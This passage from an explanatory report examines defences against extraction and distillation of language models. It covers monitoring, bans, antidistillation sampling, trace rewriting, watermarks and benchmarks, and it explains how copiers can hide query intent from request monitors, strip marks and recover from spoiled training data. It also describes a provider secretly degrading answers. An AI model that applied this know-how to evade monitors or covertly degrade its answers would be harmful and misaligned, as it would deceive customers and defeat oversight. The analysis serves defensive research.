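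A mistaken ban harms customers much more. In *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer says the company closed a business account used to produce database reports and analyse marketing images. The customer appealed but got no reply, then opened another account, which OpenAI closed for "recidivism". About a week before the first ban, the customer had replaced an API key after $100 of unexplained use. If a thief had used that key for distillation, OpenAI may have detected real distillation but wrongly blamed the customer.

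Yobelock's *Account Banned for "Distillation"* describes a ban that followed prompt testing with more than 100 automated cases, run partly on OpenAI's own evaluation platform. After a month and a half of automatic replies, a staff member apologised and moved the case to a private ticket. Both posts give only the customer's side, and a real copier could have written the same thing. They do show how little a wrongly banned customer can do while their product is offline.

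Anthropic received 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 against bans of all kinds, not only those for distillation, and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. This is not a false positive rate, because many wrongly banned customers never appeal, many guilty ones do, and the company judges its own decisions. A provider could reduce the harm from wrongful bans by slowing a suspicious account down, or asking its owner for identification, before closing it. That would also give a copier more time to collect answers, so this approach suits accounts where the evidence is weak.

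### A theoretical limit on reading requests

Even a perfect classifier of request text might not be enough to detect extraction. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that, for some simple kinds of model, a copier can hide the purpose of the requests from anyone who reads them. The copier takes the inputs that would reveal most about the model, scrambles them with a secret so that they look random, and then uses the secret to interpret the answers. Without the secret, an observer who sees every request and answer can learn no more than someone who has watched a customer ask random questions.

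The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve a problem called learning parity with noise. The problem is to recover a hidden string of zeros and ones from many sums of its digits, when some of the sums are wrong. Cryptographers have studied it for decades and believe it is hard.

Karchmer's later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), applies this to detectors. Karchmer calls a detector complete if it lets honest customers use the model freely, and sound if it stops extraction. Assuming a strong form of the parity problem is hard, no efficient detector that relies on requests alone can be both for decision trees, which are models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. An efficient detector that could tell the scrambled requests from honest random ones could be used to solve that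 problem, so it must let both through or block both.

Monitoring language models may still be useful despite this result. A language model differs from a decision tree, its honest customers write sentences rather than random strings of bits, and nobody has found a covert method for copying one. The result does rule out a general proof that reading requests is enough to stop extraction. It does not apply to checks on payment cards, network addresses or identity documents, which scrambling the requests cannot hide. The copier also still has to send the requests, and either pay for them or steal the access.

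### Monitoring customers who forbid storage

Some customers have zero data retention agreements, which forbid the provider from storing their requests and answers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has introduced a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

The two can coexist because a classifier can examine a request while the server processes it and keep only the verdict. The provider also needs some records for billing anyway, such as token counts and payment details, and can search these for the patterns described above.

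Comparing text over weeks or across accounts is harder if the provider doesn't store it. Storing embeddings instead still carries a privacy risk, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct a document from its embedding. But MMD compares averages, so a provider could in principle approximate it by keeping a running average of each account's embeddings and deleting the individual ones. An average over 1,500 requests reveals far less about any single request, but it would still show roughly what the customer works on, so a hospital or bank may want its contract to cover these averages.

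Appeals also become harder. If a provider closes such an account because a classifier flagged its requests, neither side can review those requests to check whether the classifier was right, unless the customer kept its own logs. The customer could then choose to show the provider the flagged requests.

### Sharing threat indicators

Companies exchange threat indicators to spot campaigns that use several providers. These are details that help others recognise the same operator, such as network addresses, email domains or the wording of a repeated prompt. Anthropic shares them with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shares them with other model providers, and after the July campaign it also gave its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to government information-sharing channels, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI worked with outside services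 to act on accounts whose traffic passed through them, and plans to give copies of its models on partners' systems the same protections as its own products.

Indicators of extraction go out of date quickly. Someone copying a model can rent new network addresses within hours, and an innocent user may get the old ones. A prompt template stays useful as an indicator for longer, because rewriting it can change the training data that the copier wants.

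Shared indicators also spread mistakes. A firm that one provider wrongly bans can normally move to another, but if other providers automatically copy the ban, the firm may lose access to every leading model at once without learning why. Companies could avoid this by treating another company's indicator as a reason to examine an account and requiring evidence from their own traffic before closing it. They could also share prompt templates and technical details without customers' names or documents. This would protect privacy and probably lose little, since a copier can change a false name more easily than any other part of an account.

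## Altering or marking answers to hinder copying

A provider that cannot tell copiers from customers can still change its model's answers. Some changes reduce how much a student model, meaning one trained on the answers, learns from them. Others add a hidden mark that the student picks up in training. This does not prevent copying, but the provider can later look for the mark in the student as possible proof that copying happened.

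### Rewording, corrupting and shortening answers

The simplest methods alter an answer after the model has generated it. The provider can have a second model paraphrase the answer, to try to keep the student model from learning the teacher's exact patterns. The provider can also poison the data by replacing some answers with plausible wrong ones, truncate long answers, or remove the worked reasoning and return only the result.

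Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine versions of these defences on a teacher with 14 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion, both from the Qwen family. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general topics. Jiang applied each defence to the same answers and trained a fresh student on each altered set. Jiang also scored the altered teacher, to see what honest customers would lose. These are the results for the strongest version of each defence:

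| Defence | Student, mathematics (MATH500) | Student, programming (HumanEval+) | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | about 72% |
| 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | about 68% |
| Worked reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

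Removing the reasoning was the only change that made much difference. It more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not affect its programming score, perhaps because a program already contains the method for solving the problem. Paraphrasing probably fails because a reworded solution is still correct.

The teacher's fall to 12.6% is odd, since removing the working from a finished solution should not make a correct answer wrong. If the software lost many answers along with the working, the student trained partly on broken examples, and the experiment exaggerates the effect of hiding reasoning.

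The student may also have had little to learn. In the Trace Inversion experiments described earlier, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any training, more than Jiang's student scored after training on unaltered answers. The test settings may differ, but if unaltered answers did not improve the student, the defence had no gain to prevent. Jiang's copier also did no filtering. A real copier could remove many of the poisoned answers by running programs and checking arithmetic.

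### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also alter an answer while the model is generating it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) steers the provider's model, the teacher, towards tokens that are plausible but would harm a student model trained on them. The provider does not know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small open model, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

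The provider measures the proxy's error on a set of problems and calculates the gradient g, the direction in which changing the proxy's parameters θ raises that error fastest. It then gives every possible next token v a value:

Δ(v) = [ln p(v; θ + εg) − ln p(v; θ)] / ε

In this formula, p(v; θ) is the proxy's probability for the token and ε is a small number such as 0.0001. The formula compares the proxy with a slightly worse copy of itself. If the worse copy finds a token more probable, Δ is positive, and training on that token pulls a student towards the worse copy. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

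exp(ln p_T(v) / τ + λΔ(v))

where p_T(v) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Finding harmful tokens by taking a trial training step on each one and measuring the error again would be far too slow for a large vocabulary. Savani and colleagues showed that, for very small steps, comparing the two proxies gives the same ranking, so the provider needs only two extra runs of a small model for each token it generates.

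In the leaking espresso machine example, the probabilities are 70% for "gasket", 20% for "valve" and 10% for "hose" at a temperature of 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for "gasket", 0.5 for "valve" and 0 for "hose", the new probabilities are 49.7%, 38.6% and 11.7%. The machine's owner now reads "valve" almost twice as often, although "gasket" is still the better answer.

The teacher did lose accuracy in the experiments, but less than when the researchers simply added randomness. At one setting, a student from a different model family ended up worse at mathematics than if it had not trained on the traces, while the teacher kept 70% accuracy. When the researchers achieved the same effect by raising the temperature, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

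Accuracy also does not fully measure the harm to users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that traces must remain fluent, because unnatural ones are less useful to legitimate readers. Copiers can also notice strange text, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a method that changes only a few influential parts of a trace, making the alteration harder to detect. Concealing the changes may be necessary, since the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

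A copier can also undo much of the damage with more training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen student on traces altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. At the two weaker strengths, which reduced the teacher's score by 10% and 30%, the student almost completely caught up with one trained on clean traces and did better than one trained only with reinforcement learning. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it reduced the teacher's score by 86%.

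The same researchers gave a small open model the summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini and asked it to reconstruct the full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these reconstructions did about as well as students trained on the real hidden traces. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that altering single answers probably cannot stop distillation, because a student model can learn from any answer that keeps its useful information. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only mathematics, but serious copiers use reinforcement learning, so a defence that fails against it is of limited use.

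### Rewriting the reasoning trace

Another approach has a separate model rewrite each trace so that it still reads well and reaches the same answer but is poor training material for a student model. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), an optimising model proposed rewriting instructions, and the researchers scored each one by how much it harmed several proxy students. The optimiser then used the scores to propose better instructions.

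The best rewriting instruction cut student models' accuracy by as much as 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. But the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion. A provider defending its strongest model has no stronger one to correct it, and would also have to pay for rewriting every trace.

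Paraphrasing the altered traces made them even worse training material. Ma and colleagues focused on supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a student would recover with reinforcement learning.

Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting work mainly on reasoning traces, which the big American providers already withhold, so these methods matter more to providers that want to show customers a full trace.

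### Giving many accounts the same random choices

A copier who spreads requests over thousands of accounts normally gets thousands of independent answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove that independence without changing the probability of any answer. Software that picks tokens at random starts from a number called a seed. In this method, the provider groups questions by meaning, counts how many each account has asked in each group, and derives the seed from the group and the count.

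A customer with one account never gets the same seed twice, so the answers vary normally. But if a hundred accounts each ask their first question about fractions, their answers all start from the same seed and tend to resemble each other, so the copier pays for a hundred examples but gets closer to one distinct example.

In the simplest case, with K accounts sending T requests each, the bound on a student's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT) with ordinary sampling but only 1/√T with shared seeds. With 100 accounts, shared seeds make the bound ten times looser. Unlike limits on each account, this defence gets stronger as the copier adds accounts.

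Diao and colleagues tested it on answers from a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters:

| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on answers with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
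| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence removed between a fifth and just under half of each student's gain. That range probably overstates the protection a provider would get, because the researchers asked each question in ten wordings, and a copier who sends a million different questions relies less on repetition. Copiers could also send similar questions through one account, or use a temperature near zero, where the seed hardly matters.

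Honest users with several accounts lose some variety in the answers they receive. Diao and colleagues give the example of academics running a large evaluation and suggest that providers offer them access without shared seeds.

### Marks that survive training

A text watermark is a pattern that readers do not notice but a program can detect. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text would contain about 250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 14. Such a text would contain 300 or more green tokens by chance only about once in 8,000 tries.

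A student model trained on marked text may also learn to favour green tokens, and researchers call such watermarks radioactive. Diao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trace persisted even when only a small part of the training text was marked. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a proxy student to choose marked tokens that should leave a stronger trace after training. In its tests, this method gave a better trade-off between detection and answer quality than red and green lists.

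Ma and colleagues tried a different kind of mark. Their rewriting model inserted a secret association, in the form "trigger = target", into 10% of the teacher's traces. To test a suspect model, the provider includes the trigger in its questions and checks whether the target appears in the replies. The table shows results for three students after 20 questions. A false alarm is a detection in a model that had not trained on marked traces.

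| Mark | Teacher's accuracy | Mark found in marked students | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret trigger | 91.0% | 99–100% | 0–2% |
| Red and green lists | 71.2% | 0%, 0% and 88% | 0–1% |
| Synonym replacement | 88.8% | 100% | 99–100% |

The synonym test detected its mark in every copied model, but also in nearly every model that had not copied. The trigger worked much better and survived three attempts to remove it, including paraphrasing and deleting the words around every equals sign, though the copier in these tests didn't know what the trigger was.

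A model's response to a secret trigger is strong evidence that marked answers entered its training data, but it does not show who collected them. A developer could pick up marked text from published agent logs or resold conversations without ever querying the provider. A provider that accuses a company in public also reveals the trigger, and others can then filter it out or plant it in a rival's data. Depositing the trigger with a trusted third party beforehand would at least show that the provider had not invented it after seeing the suspect model.

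Fingerprint tests leave the answers unchanged. An investigator asks the suspect model and the original the same questions and compares the replies. This can be done even after a theft that nobody anticipated, but it proves only that the models are similar, which can also happen because they learned from the same public data.

### Six ways of copying against ten defences

Researchers usually test their own defence against one kind of copying. In October, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against six extraction methods under matched conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* Liu also led the work on the MMD detector, one of the ten defences.

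They compared the extraction methods by using each one, with 1,000 queries, to copy a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the teacher) into one with 8 billion (the student). Accuracy is the average over six tests, and similarity measures how closely the student's answers match the teacher's in meaning.

| Method | What the student trains on | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's answers as they are | 61.10% | 0.337 |
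| SODA | Pairs in which the teacher's answer beats its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Only the cleaned-up answer text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Answers to templates and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeated comparisons of its own attempts with the teacher's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | A contest with a model that tries to spot the student's answers | 55.80% | 0.148 |

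The simplest method did about as well as any, and the number of queries mattered surprisingly little. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, while its similarity to the teacher fell and its answers became repetitive. The student was already a trained chat model from the teacher's family, so it probably had most of these abilities at the start.

Liu and colleagues then used Qwen models to test antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and DOGe against three of the extraction methods. All three defenses are meant to spoil training. DOGe tries to do this by retraining the teacher's last layer to produce answers that are poor training data.

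| Student's accuracy | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest effect was 3.5 percentage points, and two combinations slightly improved the student. Trace rewriting never lowered a student's score by more than a point, compared with a reduction of up to 61.3% in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. Ma and colleagues' students trained on long mathematical reasoning and took mathematics tests. In the benchmark, 80% of the questions came from ordinary chats, and most of the tests were multiple choice. Trace rewriting may therefore protect worked mathematics but little else.

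The marks did no better. The radioactive watermark's test gave a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a signal at least as strong. With QEDKS, the p-value was about 0.000000025 for students trained on marked answers, but it was almost the same for a student trained on unmarked answers. With SeqKD, the test found no clear signal in either student. A provider that tested only its suspect's model in the QEDKS case would have accused an innocent developer with apparent odds of about 40 million to one. Any such test therefore needs comparison models known not to have been trained on marked answers.

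The benchmark's fingerprint test, DuFFin, measured how often each model agreed with the teacher on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three copies scored 0.25, 0.25 and 0.47, while the four controls, models that had not copied the teacher, scored between 0.28 and 0.71. A randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen control only 17% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Three of the controls were difficult cases because they were Qwen models, which probably share much of their training with the Qwen teacher. But two of the copies also scored below the fourth control, a Mistral model.

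Copiers can also rewrite marked answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues did this either with a paraphrasing program or by translating the answers into French and back. The table gives the student's accuracy, with its similarity to the teacher in brackets. A student trained on unmarked answers scored 58.3% (0.37).

| Mark | Trained on marked answers | Paraphrased first | Translated first |
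|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | 60.3% (0.33) | 56.7% (0.14) | 48.9% (0.04) |
| GINSEW, a hidden wave in the token probabilities | 56.3% (0.38) | 56.2% (0.17) | 51.1% (0.05) |
| Radioactive watermark | 58.1% (0.38) | 56.1% (0.17) | 48.6% (0.09) |

Paraphrasing lowered the student's accuracy by up to four points and roughly halved its similarity to the teacher. Translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Rewriting answers to remove a mark therefore makes the copied model worse, although a better paraphraser would do less damage. The experiment does not show whether rewriting removes marks, because none of the three marks had left a convincing signal in these students to begin with.

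The benchmark was much smaller than a real extraction campaign can be. Its student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and it allowed 100 to 10,000 queries, whereas the companies that Anthropic accused made millions of them. With that much data, a weak mark might become detectable, and a small loss in training might grow or disappear. The results mainly suggest that a defence can work in its inventors' tests and fail elsewhere.

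### Secretly altering suspects' answers

In their September advisory, the American agencies nonetheless tell companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions. Providers could vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct information by different routes or make the style inconsistent. They could also send suspected operators to less capable models without telling them.

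The experiments offer little support for the milder suggestions, since heavy paraphrasing did not hurt the performance of Jiang's student model at all. Limiting reasoning has more effect, but it also hurts users who need the reasoning. Serving a weaker model may not make copying harder, since Lambert observes that the best teacher is often a smaller model.

The advice also leaves open how sure a provider must be. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), a report for the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, describes the advice as covering high-confidence cases. The difference is large, since 91% of the flagged requests in the earlier example were innocent even though the detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%.

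Suppose the espresso firm tests its chatbot by sending 500 similar questions from a new account, and the provider mistakes this for distillation. If the provider blocks the requests, the firm knows immediately and can appeal. If the provider secretly switches the firm to a weaker model, the chatbot starts recommending the wrong parts. The firm probably blames its own system prompt and spends weeks rewriting it, while its customers buy valves they don't need. If the account belongs to a reseller, all the students and hobbyists using it get worse answers too.

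Varying the style of a correct answer does not deceive customers in any way that matters, but supplying a cheaper model under the name of an expensive one does, and it is what the dishonest resellers did. A provider could argue that it owes nothing to copiers who have broken its terms, but this would not justify deceiving customers it has wrongly suspected.

A serious argument for keeping these safeguards secret is that automated attacks can use visible blocks to search for wording that gets through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post critical of the practice, acknowledges this but points out that users cannot report false positives they cannot see, so the provider loses both the information it needs to fix them and much of the incentive to do so.

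Anthropic tried something close to the agencies' advice three months before they gave it. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it openly moved requests that looked like distillation to the older Opus 4.8. But it secretly limited Fable's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, using methods that included modifying prompts and adjusting the model's internal state. The forum post quotes the passage in Fable's system card that disclosed these limits and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The launch announcement did not mention them.

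AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic gave way within about a day. Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", with a reason returned to API customers. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the company's apology to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff". A reader of the forum post, citing Anthropic's developer account, says the visible version wrongly flags many more requests. Making the fallback visible therefore also had a downside for honest users, though they could see when it affected them.

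Since the advisory, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicised measures including refusals, bans and limits on moving reasoning blocks, all of which a customer can notice. Neither company has listed secretly giving worse answers among its measures, though a provider that did so would have reason to keep quiet. A provider could keep some of the advantage of secrecy by stating in its terms that it may limit suspected copiers, then waiting a few days before notifying the account's owner. It would never return an answer it knows to be false. The copier would lose a few days of data, and a wrongly suspected customer would get a refund and could appeal the decision.
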